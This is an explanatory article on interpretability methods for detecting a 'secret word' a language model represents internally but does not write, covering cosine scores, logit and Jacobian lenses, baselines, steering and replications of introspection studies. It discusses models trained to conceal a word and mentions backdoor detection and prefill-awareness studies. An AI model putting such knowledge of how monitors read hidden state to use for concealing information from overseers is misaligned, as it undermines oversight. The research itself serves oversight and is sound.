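# Reading a secret word from a language model's residual stream while its text stays the same

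## The residual stream, word directions and the cosine score

A language model can carry information about a word that it never writes. Suppose a user asks a model to copy out a sentence about a painting and to think of lanterns while copying. The copy normally doesn't mention lanterns, but the numbers the model computes while producing each word may still depend on the instruction to think of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, test for this by comparing those numbers with a fixed direction that represents the word. The result is a cosine between −1 and +1, and much of the evidence about unwritten words rests on this score or a similar measure.

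The secret word is the word that the model holds but should not write. An experimenter may state it in the prompt, as in the lantern example, and the model can then copy information about its tokens forward to the positions where it writes. Developers can also train a word into a model. They make a Taboo model, for instance, by fine-tuning it (giving it a short round of extra training) on examples that hint at one word but never state it. The prompt of a Taboo model neither contains the word nor hints at it, so any information about the word in the model's internal vectors comes from its weights (the numbers set by training) or from hints it has already written.

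### From tokens to the next word

A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, starts by cutting its input into tokens: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width of the model and usually runs to several thousand. That vector is the first state of the *residual stream* at the token's position. Every layer then reads the stream, computes an update and adds it:

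$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + a_{\ell,t} + m_{\ell,t}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual vector that enters layer $\ell$ at position $t$. The term $a_{\ell,t}$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and $m_{\ell,t}$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on position $t$ alone. Attention lets the word "lantern" in an instruction affect the vectors at a later position, where the model is copying "painting".

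*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude models, describes the stream as a memory shared by all the layers. The vector holds little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and the information for predicting the next token at the last. Because each layer only adds to the stream, a vector that layer 10 contributes is still part of the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. This is one reason to look for a word along one fixed direction at many depths.

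After the last layer the model rescales the vector (the "normalisation" step) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Write $r_w$ for the row that belongs to token $w$. The inner product of that row with the normalised vector is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits of all tokens into probabilities:

$$z_w = r_w \cdot \operatorname{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

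Software outside the network then picks a token, either the most probable one or one sampled according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. In many experiments on secret words, researchers skip this step and supply the response themselves as *prefilled text*, which the model processes as if it had generated it. The response is then identical in every condition, so any difference in the residual vectors must come from the prompt or the weights.

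### The logit lens and the cosine score

The *logit lens* applies the output formula to an earlier layer by replacing $h_L$ with $h_\ell$, which gives $\operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{norm}(h_\ell))$. In August 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to residual vectors from the middle of the model and read off the highest-scoring tokens at each layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) counts the logit lens among the "vocabulary lenses", methods that project intermediate states into token space.

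The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary. A researcher who already knows the secret word can ask something narrower: how well does this one residual vector line up with this one word? The *cosine score* is the answer, at one layer and one token position:

$$\cos(h,u) = \frac{h \cdot u}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

The cosine score is +1 when the residual vector $h$ and the word direction $u$ point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Gurnee and colleagues use the same kind of probe with their own word directions to test whether a particular concept is present above a threshold.

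With the unembedding row as the direction, the cosine and the logit are almost the same quantity. Most recent open models use RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g_i$. The root mean square of $h$ is $\lVert h \rVert/\sqrt{d}$, so, leaving out the tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\operatorname{norm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\, g \odot \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

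where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Take the inner product with the row $r_w$. It makes no difference whether the gain multiplies $h$ or the row, so move it to the row and define $u_w = g \odot r_w$. Then

$$z_w = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{u_w \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert} = \sqrt{d}\;\lVert u_w \rVert \,\cos(h, u_w)$$

A toy model with four dimensions makes the identity easy to check. Let $h = (2, 4, -2, 1)$ and $u_w = (0, 3, 0, 4)$, both of length 5. Their inner product is 16, so the cosine is 16/25 = 0.64, and the formula gives a logit of 2 × 5 × 0.64 = 6.4. Computing the logit directly gives the same result. The root mean square of $h$ is 2.5, so the rescaled vector is (0.8, 1.6, −0.8, 0.4), and its inner product with $u_w$ is 4.8 + 1.6 = 6.4. Doubling $h$ changes neither the cosine nor the logit.

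Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a bias. Murphy and Brostow fold the subtraction into the row along with the gain. The identity then holds for the mean-subtracted $h$, with an added constant term for each token.

For one word in one model, the cosine score and the logit-lens logit rise and fall together because the factor $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert u_w \rVert$ is fixed. But the two measures can put different words in a different order. If $d = 4096$, then $\sqrt{d} = 64$, so a word with a cosine of 0.10 and a row of length 1 has a logit of 6.4, while a word with a cosine of 0.08 and a row of length 1.5 has a logit of about 7.7. Ranks and probabilities also depend on the logits of all the other tokens. In a 2026 study of residual-stream geometry, Guda stresses that a token ranks first because its logit is higher than every other token's, which is not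 evidence that the model stores the token along the token's own row.

Leaving out the gain changes where a word direction points as well as its length. If a row is (1, 1) and the gain is (2, 0.5), the folded row is (2, 0.5), which lies 31 degrees away from the original. A researcher who uses the raw row from the weight file therefore measures a somewhat different angle, and the identity with the logit no longer holds. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026), which measures a model's uncertainty with directions for words such as those that express doubt, includes the gain in its word directions.

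One reason to use the cosine instead of the simpler inner product is that the length of a residual vector is partly a matter of convention. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that for any positive factor there is a network that computes the same function with its residual stream at a given layer multiplied by that factor. This rescaling would change the inner product, making comparisons between layers meaningless, but would leave the cosine unchanged. Ignoring length also seems to lose little information. Guda found that the lengths of residual vectors varied very little across the models in that study, so most of what distinguishes one vector from another is direction.

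The angle between a residual vector and a word direction is a real property of an RMS-normalised network, rather than of the coordinates chosen to describe it. If someone could stretch the residual space along one axis and compensate in the weights, leaving every output unchanged, a cosine of 0.10 could become 0.05 or 0.20 without any change in what the model does. Murphy and Brostow prove that RMS normalisation rules this out. A stretch changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so the normalisation rescales each vector by a different amount, and no linear adjustment of the weights can correct for that. Only rotations, with or without a uniform change of scale, leave the function intact, and rotating the residual vectors and word directions together preserves every cosine between them. Whether the angle measures the presence of a word depends on the direction and the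 baseline.

### How large is a large cosine?

A cosine of 0.10 is large for a high-dimensional space, and most of the published curves are easy to misjudge without knowing this. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an expected cosine of zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64, or 0.0156, for $d = 4096$. A cosine of 0.10 is therefore 6.4 standard deviations from zero, and a random direction would score that high less than once in ten billion draws.

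The 6.4 matches the logit in the example above because the logit is the length of the word's row times $\sqrt{d}\cos(h,u_w)$, which is the number of standard deviations. A logit-lens logit is thus a z-score against random directions, multiplied by the row's length.

The significance of a cosine score also depends on whether the researcher chose the word in advance. A cosine of 0.0625, four standard deviations above the mean, would be striking for a single preselected word. But in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens with random directions, about three would score that high by chance. Searching the whole vocabulary for a hidden word therefore requires a much higher threshold than testing for "lantern" alone.

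All this makes the method look better than it is, because neither residual vectors nor word directions are random. Murphy and Brostow compared the pattern of cosines among the unembedding rows of 1,456 English words across five families of models. The patterns agreed at 0.64 on a scale where unrelated patterns score 0 and identical ones 1, so the models do not place their rows at random. Residual vectors are also unevenly spread. Guda estimated how many dimensions the differences between residual vectors effectively fill, after removing the direction of the predicted token. The estimate averaged 13.6 over 96 open-ended story prompts, in models with thousands of dimensions. Differences among 96 prompts can fill at most 95 dimensions, so the estimate is weak evidence about the stream's full capacity, but evenly spread vectors would have given a figure near 95.

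Cosines that arise by chance are larger when the vectors and directions lie mostly in the same few dimensions. If both lay mostly within a shared set of 400 dimensions, the standard deviation of these cosines would be 1/20, or 0.05, and a cosine of 0.10 would be only two standard deviations from zero.

A handful of very large coordinates can distort the cosine score even more. Suppose one coordinate carries 90 per cent of the squared length of every residual vector, and the entry of "lantern" on that coordinate is five times the typical size. That coordinate alone then gives "lantern" a cosine of about 0.074 at every position of every text, which is nearly five standard deviations by the naive count. It also hides real signals, because it increases the vector length in the cosine's denominator. A cosine of 0.10 between the word and the rest of the vector shrinks to about 0.03 when this coordinate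 is included in the length.

Murphy and Brostow found such coordinates in the late-layer activations of 7 of 17 language models, counting those whose variance was more than ten times the median and which dominated one of the main axes of variation. Averaging the score over all the tokens of a response, which is standard practice, does not remove their effect, because averaging does not change a component that is the same at every token.

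One remedy is *mean-centring*. The researcher runs the model on prompts unrelated to any secret word, averages the residual vectors at the chosen layer, and subtracts this mean $m$ before taking the cosine, so the score becomes $\cos(h - m, u_w)$. This removes whatever is constant across contexts, including giant coordinates. If a coordinate varies widely between contexts, centring does not remove that variation, and the researcher also has to rescale the coordinates. If the prompts used for the mean contained the word, the subtraction would remove part of the signal. The centred cosine is no longer proportional to the logit, so the identity derived above does not apply to it.

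The other remedies replace the theoretical null with a measured one. For the *unrelated-word baseline*, the researcher takes a set of words unrelated to the prompt, such as "umbrella" and "kaleidoscope" when the secret word is "lantern", and computes their scores on the same residual vectors. The crowding of dimensions and the giant coordinates affect these words too, so their spread shows how much a cosine varies by chance in this model, at this layer, on this text. If the secret word's score falls within that spread, it is not evidence of the word, even if the theoretical null places it many standard deviations from zero.

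This baseline can mislead because an unusual word can score higher than the others whatever the prompt, like the imaginary "lantern" with the oversized entry. The *no-mention baseline* corrects for this. The model processes the same text after a prompt that never mentions the word, and the researcher scores the word again. Suppose "lantern" scores 0.09 with the secret prompt, while unrelated words average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its score is then four standard deviations above their average. But if "lantern" also scores 0.07 when no prompt has mentioned it, only 0.02 of the score comes from the secret. For a word implanted by fine-tuning, the equivalent baseline is the word's score on the same text in the model before fine-tuning.

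Few published numbers come with both baselines. Gurnee and colleagues report that without an instruction, their target concepts almost never appeared in the lens readout. This is reassuring, but they measured how often the target concept ranked first in the whole vocabulary, and a word can have a raised cosine without ranking first. They also found that mentioning a concept can raise it in the readout almost as much as an instruction to focus on it. A score above the no-mention baseline therefore shows that the word reached the later positions, but not that the model followed an instruction to think of it.

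### Which direction stands for the word?

The unembedding row is the easiest direction to use because it comes with the model and needs no example prompts or training. But it rests on a strong assumption, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in fine-tuned models, states explicitly: a concept at an intermediate layer must already lie along the direction it will have at the output. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, since only the last layers have to match $W_U$ and earlier layers may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows. The assumption fails badly in some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two openly released model families. They attributed this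 partly to "representational drift", in which features tend to change direction from layer to layer. A low cosine with the raw row at a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that a word is absent, though a high cosine is still informative with proper baselines.

A *concept vector* avoids the assumption because researchers build it at the layer where they will use it. In Gurnee and colleagues' method, the researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about lanterns", records the residual vector just before the response begins, and subtracts the average of the vectors for 100 other concepts. This removes what all such prompts have in common. The remaining vector can represent related ideas such as light, camping and old ships, as well as any plan for how to begin an answer about lanterns, so a high score might reflect any of these.

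To train a *linear probe*, the researcher collects residual vectors from contexts with and without the word and fits a direction that separates the two sets. The probe can detect the word in whatever form the layer stores it, but it can also pick up any other difference between the sets, such as the phrasing of the prompts that contained the word. A direction that separates the examples well may also have no influence on what the model writes.

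The *Jacobian-lens direction* corrects for the layers between an earlier layer and the output by carrying the unembedding row back through the earlier layer's average effect on the model's present and later outputs. Fitting the lens means estimating this average from generic text. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand prompts, while *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, refitted the lens for one model on 100 passages. At the last layer there is nothing to correct, so the Jacobian-lens direction is the same as that of the raw unembedding row. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two directions agree closely over the last several layers but differ more in earlier ones, where the Jacobian version still gives readable words and the raw row often does not. They still call the logit lens quite useful in practice, so it remains an option when a model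 has no fitted Jacobian lens.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, also distinguishes the Jacobian lens from the logit lens by how researchers use them. They can add a Jacobian-lens direction to the residual stream to push the model towards or away from a word, but they use the logit lens mainly to read the stream.

Scores along different directions are not interchangeable, even for the same word. When Gurnee and colleagues approximated each concept vector by its best combination of 16 Jacobian-lens directions, the combination accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance. That corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25 between the concept vector and its approximation. A model could therefore score well above baseline on the concept vector for "lantern" and near baseline on the Jacobian-lens direction,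 or the reverse. The choice of measure also matters, even when the directions are the same. *Gathered, Not Admitted* compared two measures built on the same Jacobian-lens directions, the rank of a concept in the readout and its weight in a sparse combination of directions. They correlated at only 0.24, and the weight was exactly zero in about 91 per cent of cases.

### Words and tokens

The unembedding matrix has one row per token, and words and tokens do not always match one to one. Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat "lantern" at the start of a text, " lantern" after a space, and "Lantern" with a capital as different tokens with different rows. In English prose a word nearly always follows a space, so the row with the leading space is usually the right one. A researcher can instead score every spelling and keep the highest cosine. This is legitimate as long as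 the unrelated words are scored the same way, because the highest of four scores is usually higher than a single score, even for a word that is not there.

Many words have no single row because they span several tokens. Murphy and Brostow used only words that were single tokens with a leading space in the tokenizers of all five model families. They also excluded short words, function words and words not in a dictionary, which left 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words. Braun and colleagues dropped every multi-token term from their lists. Excluding these words avoids the problem, but it biases an experiment towards common words, and a researcher who did not choose the secret word may not have the option.

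*Silent Dissent* used first tokens instead for names, such as those of universities and countries. It took the first token of each content word in a name, removed any token that two competing names shared, and kept the best rank among the remaining tokens in the lens readout. First tokens can mislead, because if a tokenizer splits "kaleidoscope" after "kale", a high score for the first token may mean only that the text is about vegetables. Concept vectors and probes don't have this problem because they come from whole prompts, not from rows of the matrix, which is a practical reason to prefer them when the secret word is long or rare.

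## Why a word can be present while the text stays the same

Suppose "lantern" scores well above both baselines while a model copies a sentence about a painting, and the copy is perfect. Computing the score does not alter the text if the probe is written correctly, but carrying "lantern" in the residual stream still can. Whether it does depends on how strongly the model favours the next token, what later layers and positions do with the word, and how strictly one defines "alter".

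### Reading the stream and writing to it

To score a word, a researcher attaches a *hook* to one layer. The hook is a small function that runs each time the layer finishes. It copies the residual vector $h$, computes the cosine between the copy and the word direction, and appends the result to a list. The next layer receives the original $h$, and no later computation in the network uses the list, so the model produces the same logits and tokens as it would without the hook. The score can affect the text only if someone acts on it, for instance by blocking responses that score too high.

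*Steering* changes the computation itself. Before the next layer receives the vector, the researcher replaces it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha u$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Take the toy vectors $h = (2, 4, -2, 1)$ and $u = (0, 3, 0, 4)$ again. Reading gives a cosine of 0.64 and leaves $h$ as it was. Steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ produces $(2, 5.5, -2, 3)$, which has a cosine of 0.83 with $u$, and every later layer works from the new vector. If the text then changes, the researcher caused the change.

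In PyTorch, a neural network library, the same kind of hook can read a layer's output or steer the model by changing it. If the hook returns nothing, the layer's output is kept, and if it returns a new value, that value replaces the output. Code meant only to read the output can still steer the model by accident. If it subtracts the mean from $h$ itself instead of from a copy, the next layer receives the centred vector. Running the model on the same text with and without the hook can reveal this mistake, because the logits should be identical.

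A direction that is good for reading a concept may be poor for steering it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reviews work on the idea that models represent concepts as directions. It treats "a linear probe can measure the concept" and "adding a vector can modify the concept" as separate versions of the hypothesis. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found an example of this difference in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Residual vectors fell along an orderly curve according to how uncertain the model was about the next token, so the uncertainty was easy to decode, but pushing the vectors from one end of the curve to the other barely changed the uncertainty of the output. A high cosine for "lantern" could likewise come from a component that has little influence on what the model writes.

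### The next token can win by a wide margin

A word can also have a direct influence on the logits and still never appear. In a model with $d = 4096$ and word directions of length 1, a token's logit is 64 times its cosine with the final residual vector. Suppose "lantern" has a cosine of 0.10 at the last layer and the correct next word, "painting", has a cosine of 0.35. Their logits are 6.4 and 22.4, and the softmax turns the difference into a ratio of probabilities:

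$$\frac{p_{\text{lantern}}}{p_{\text{painting}}} = e^{6.4 - 22.4} = e^{-16} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-7}$$

If the margin is the same at every step, the chance of "lantern" appearing anywhere in 100 sampled tokens is about one in 90,000. With *greedy decoding*, in which the software always picks the most probable token, it never appears. The component still makes "lantern" 600 times more probable than it would be with a cosine of zero. In that case, the word would be only $1.9 \times 10^{-10}$ times as likely as "painting".

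The result depends heavily on the text. Suppose "lantern" still has a cosine of 0.10, but the best next token has a cosine of only 0.15, as it might where a story could continue in many ways. If the other tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 have random directions, the softmax terms $e^{z}$ are about 14,800 for the best token, 600 for "lantern", and 165,000 for all the others together. "Lantern" then has a probability of 0.33 per cent at each step and a 28 per cent chance of appearing within 100 tokens.

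Real models often concentrate probability on one token as strongly as the copying example assumes, at least on their own text. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The median was 0.02 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms) when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processed its own chat responses. At that entropy, the top token has a probability of at least 99.7 per cent. On ordinary web text, the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to a choice among nearly six equally likely tokens. The low median doesn't describe the few high-entropy positions in the model's own responses, where a secret word is most likely to surface.

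The margin argument also covers only the secret word, and related words have similar directions. If the directions for "light" and "lantern" have a cosine of 0.4, the lantern component adds about 0.04 to the cosine for "light", which raises its logit by 2.6 and multiplies its odds by 13. If "light" had a probability of 1 per cent, it now has nearly 12 per cent. A story could therefore come to mention many lamps and evening windows while the probability of "lantern" stayed negligible. This is unlikely when the model is copying a text, because "light" is as wrong as "lantern" when the next word is "painting".

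### Later layers can remove or outweigh the word

A word's output logit depends on the cosine at the last layer, which can be much lower than the cosine at a middle layer. Suppose the residual vector at layer 20 has length 50 and a component of 10 along the lantern direction. The cosine is 0.20, and the logit lens would give "lantern" a logit of 12.8. A later layer may then remove the component by adding its opposite. Alternatively, later layers may leave the component unchanged but add enough in perpendicular directions to increase the vector's length to 200. The cosine then falls to 0.05 and the logit to 3.2.

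The cosine between the residual stream and the word direction falls with depth whether layers remove the word or only dilute it. To tell which happened, a researcher can take the inner product of each layer's update with the word direction. It is clearly negative where a layer removes the word and close to zero where the word is only diluted.

The secret word's signal may fall near the end because the last layers have to produce the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found that their lens readout switched to that token in the final few layers, even when it had shown other concepts earlier. If a model keeps its working content in the middle layers and then makes room for the output, it would routinely hold words that it doesn't write.

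Representing a word in the middle layers can also help a model avoid writing it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a Claude model sentences that implied a concept and asked for an answer that avoided it. For example, after a sentence about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, the model had to name a country that the sentence did not describe. They then removed the Jacobian-lens direction for the implied concept, "France" in this example, at different depths. Removing it from the late layers made the model less likely to write the word, but removing it from the early part of the middle layers made the model write the word roughly five times as often. Removing the direction of another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. The early representation therefore helped the model avoid the word, so a word whose score is high in the middle layers and low at the end can still affect the text.

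### Attention can leave the word where it is

A word can affect what the model writes later even if it never reaches the output at its own position. At each layer, attention computes a *key* and a *value* from the residual vector at every earlier position, and a *query* from the current one. The better the query matches a key, the more weight that key's value gets in the update. The model keeps every layer's keys and values in memory, so if layer 60 removes "lantern" at one position, a later position can still retrieve it from the keys and values layer 30 stored there.

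Whether a later position reads the word depends on its query. If one of 200 earlier positions carries the word and all the keys match the query equally well, that position gets an attention weight of 0.5 per cent. If the user then asks what the model was thinking of, and the new query raises that key's match score by 8, the weight rises to 94 per cent, although the stored vector hasn't changed.

G. and Lindsey showed this kind of delayed effect. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its answer for it with words about haggis. The model also had to report afterwards whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer, and it tended to report correctly that someone had. The researchers then replaced the stored keys and values of the user's prompt with those from a prompt that asked about haggis directly. This changed the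 model's report even when they did it after the model had finished its answer. In the five subject areas where the model reliably detected the inserted text, its probability of reporting it started between 0.56 and 0.99. The replacement reduced that probability to below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. Information about the intended topic had remained at the earlier tokens, and the model used it when it judged its own answer.

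Gurnee and colleagues saw similar selectivity when they added the direction for "lightning" to the residual stream during the user's turn. The model did not mention lightning until the point in its reply where it had to report an injected thought.

These results limit what we can conclude from a fall to baseline at the last layer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, observed such a fall in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and inferred that the held word had effectively no effect on the output. This holds for the word's direct contribution to its own logit at that position. But earlier layers may already have used "lantern" to change the logits of other tokens, and later positions can retrieve it from the middle layers. In the same paper, Lindsey also forced an unrelated word such as "bread" into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say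 it. Opus 4.1 usually apologised and said it was an accident. It apologised less often if Lindsey had added the concept vector for "bread" at suitable layers before the forced word, but adding the vector afterwards had no similar effect.

A model that correctly names the word when asked later did not necessarily represent it while writing the text. If the user's instruction contains "lantern", the model can use attention to retrieve the word from the instruction when it answers.

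### Three strengths of "unchanged"

"The text stays the same" can mean at least three things, all of which compare a model that has the secret word with the same model without it.

- *Same greedy tokens:* the most probable token is the same at every step of the response.
- *Same probabilities:* every token has the same probability at every step of the response.
- *No later effect:* the probabilities also remain the same in whatever comes after the response, including the answers to any later question.

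Each standard is stricter than the one before. A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show how far apart they are. The model is copying the sentence and has reached the word "painting":

| Next token | Logit without the secret | Probability | Logit with the secret | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| painting | 5 | 98.1% | 5 | 93.6% |
| picture | 1 | 1.8% | 1 | 1.7% |
| lantern | −2 | 0.1% | 2 | 4.7% |

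Greedy decoding writes "painting" with or without the secret, so a researcher who compares the two outputs finds no difference, even though the probabilities differ. If the software samples instead, and ten steps of the response have probabilities like these, "lantern" appears at least once in 38 per cent of responses with the secret and in about 1 per cent without it. The text after the response also differs if the user asks which word the model had in mind, because the model answers "lantern" with the secret and has no secret word to give without it.

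A model can also keep the probabilities the same throughout its response and still fail the strictest standard, if attention retrieves the word only when the question arrives. Nearly every capable model will fail this standard for a word that the user put in the prompt, because the model can still attend to the prompt. A claim that a prompted word "has no effect" therefore makes sense only if it refers to the response itself.

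Exact equality of probabilities is too much to ask of a real network, since almost any change to the prompt moves the residual vectors slightly. The usual measure of the difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$D = \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ with the secret and $q_v$ its probability without it. It gives the average evidence per sampled token, in nats, that an observer who knows both distributions gains about which one produced the text. In the table it is 0.14, so about seven tokens are enough to change the odds by a factor of 2.7. In the earlier example with a margin of 16, and with every other logit held fixed, it is about $6 \times 10^{-7}$, and the observer would need some 1.6 million tokens. The secret changes the distribution in both examples, but in one of them no reader could realistically find out from the text.

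### What prefilled text can and cannot show

Prefilled text is the same with and without the secret only because the experimenter supplied it. If "lantern" has a higher score under the secret prompt, the study has shown that the model represents the word over those tokens, but not that it would have written those tokens itself, since it might have written "lantern" right away.

The missing evidence is often easy to collect, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each position of the supplied text. If the supplied token is the most probable one at every step, greedy decoding would have produced the same text. Multiplying the probabilities of the supplied tokens gives the chance that sampling would have produced it. For a 20-token sentence, a probability of 0.95 per token gives a 36 per cent chance of producing the whole sentence, while 0.99 gives 82 per cent.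 If a study reports these results under both prompts, its conclusions can cover the model's own text as well as the supplied text.

Another difficulty is that a model may not treat supplied text as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted passages that contradicted a model's consistent preferences on harmless questions, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. When asked whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 per cent of the contradictory passages, depending on the insertion method, and never flagged untampered text. With the most effective prompting, it flagged 95 per cent of inserted reasoning. Models also often drifted back to their usual preference without flagging anything. A supplied story or essay should carry more risk than a sentence the user has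 just asked the model to copy, since the model would probably have written that sentence anyway.

G. and Lindsey found that the direction along which Llama represented uncertainty in its own replies was nearly perpendicular to the one for replies that the researchers had swapped in from another model, even in the same chat format. The same was true of surprise. They didn't measure representations of words, but if those shift in the same way, a cosine from supplied text may not carry over to text that the model writes itself.

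Letting the model write freely avoids these problems, but the secret may then shape the text, and a probe can pick up the word from hints in that text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) makes this point about probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. When models wrote their answers freely, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the hidden states. With prefilled text, such hints can't explain a difference between two prompts, because they are the same in both. The strongest design therefore uses supplied text to show that the word is represented, and free generation, or at least the probabilities of the supplied tokens, to show what the model would have written.

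The cosines of 0.10 and 0.35 are invented, so this arithmetic doesn't show that real models hold words this way. A trained network might keep no trace of "lantern" while it copies the text, but the explanations do predict different measurements. If a wide margin keeps the word out of the text, its score can stay above baseline up to the last layer. If later layers remove or outweigh the word, its score should peak in the middle layers and then fall. If attention fetches the word only when the model is asked for it, the score may never rise above baseline during copying, even though the model can name the word afterwards.

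## Telling a model to think of a word while it copies a sentence

The example of copying a sentence about a painting while thinking of lanterns is close to a real experiment. In a study of introspection in Claude models that Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey asked each model to write a given sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall," while thinking about an unrelated word, and to write nothing else. A second prompt was identical except that it told the model not to think about the word.

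Lindsey used 50 sentences of this kind and paired them at random with 50 words, including "aquariums", "denim", "peace" and "dirigibles". To get a concept vector for each word, Lindsey took the residual vector from a "Tell me about" prompt and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The score was the cosine between this concept vector and the residual vector at each token of the copied sentence. Another 100 unrelated words, such as "lagoons" and "beef", served as a baseline. A high score for "aquariums" means that while the model is writing a sentence about a painting, its residual stream resembles the state it is in when the model is about to talk about aquariums. Lindsey did not measure similarity to the word's unembedding row.

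In the main example, Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 to copy an unrelated sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums. At a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, the score rose clearly on some tokens under "think" and was only slightly above zero under "don't think". This layer had worked best in a different experiment, in which the model had to notice a concept vector added to its residual stream, so the choice of layer did not favour the copying result. In 16 randomly chosen pairs of word and sentence, the score was again higher on average under "think". The score jumped from token to token, and Lindsey saw no obvious pattern in where it peaked.

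The paper's list of prompts shows the sentence in the model's turn but doesn't specify whether Claude wrote it or Lindsey prefilled it. If Lindsey prefilled it, the experiment doesn't show whether Claude would have copied it correctly by itself.

### From Claude to open models

Lindsey ran the test on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. In all nine, the average score under "think" was higher than both the baseline and the score under "don't think". The gap between the two instructions typically opened in the second half of the layers and narrowed again towards the end. It was usually larger in the older, less capable models, which is surprising if models get better at holding a word in mind as they become more capable. But raw gaps are a poor way to compare models, because a cosine difference of 0.05 can be large in one model's residual stream and small in another's.

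A 2026 replication tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The researchers kept Lindsey's words and sentences but prefilled every response, so all conditions had the same tokens. Lindsey's layer-by-layer curves appear to use a cosine of zero as their baseline. The replication used a stricter baseline, a 95 per cent confidence interval computed from the scores of unrelated words. For Gemma, the researchers also subtracted the mean residual vector, computed from 50 prompts that asked only for a copy, because huge coordinates otherwise made the scores very noisy.

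Every model scored above this baseline under "think", including the smallest. Under "don't think", the scores were near the baseline, though often slightly above it. To compare models of different sizes, the researchers divided each word's gap at its peak layer by the gap's standard deviation over the 50 sentences. They searched the same 19 relative depths in every model, so models with more layers did not get more chances at a high peak. They found no clear trend with size in Qwen3 or Gemma 3, although each family has too few models to rule one out. In Tulu 3, the gap shrank at both sizes after direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This result comes from a single family, so it may not generalise.

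*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark built on the same copying task, with ten words and 50 sentences. It measures a word's signal as the length of the residual vector times the cosine. To calculate the "Engage" score, the researchers take the signal's rise over a prompt with no instruction to think of anything and divide it by the signal's standard deviation across sentences in that no-instruction condition. They then average over the ten words and report the result from the layer where it is highest. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any difference in scale between models. Choosing the best layer slightly inflates every model's score, because the highest of many noisy values tends to be above zero even if the instruction has no effect.

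An accompanying post, *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, gives results for 25 open-weight models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. Nearly all showed the Engage effect, and it was often large. The models scored between 0.059 and 0.538 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines six kinds of control, and parameter count did not predict the score. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models in the set, scored highest. In five of the seven model families, the newest model had the lowest score.

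The researchers also tracked the combined score through the training of Olmo, a family of models with public checkpoints. During pre-training, when the model learns to predict ordinary text, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.38 at the end. It changed little afterwards. These estimates have no error bars, but they suggest that a model acquires most of this ability before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

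### A small shift inside a wide band

The apparent size of the effect depends heavily on the measure, as is clearest in a separate replication on a single model, Gemma 3 27B. The researcher let the model write its own copies with greedy decoding and discarded the pairs in which it altered the sentence, which may have removed some of the strongest cases. Besides the "think" and "don't think" prompts, the replication used a no-mention prompt that asked only for the sentence. Lindsey's design did not include this condition.

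For the word "blood" and the sentence "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", the score at layer 41 of 62 was higher under "think" than under the other two conditions on nearly every token. The researcher then added a band of one standard deviation on either side, computed from the scores of 99 unrelated words. The difference between "think" and "don't think" was tiny compared with the band, and both curves lay inside it almost everywhere, so the unrelated-word baseline alone would have suggested that there was no effect.

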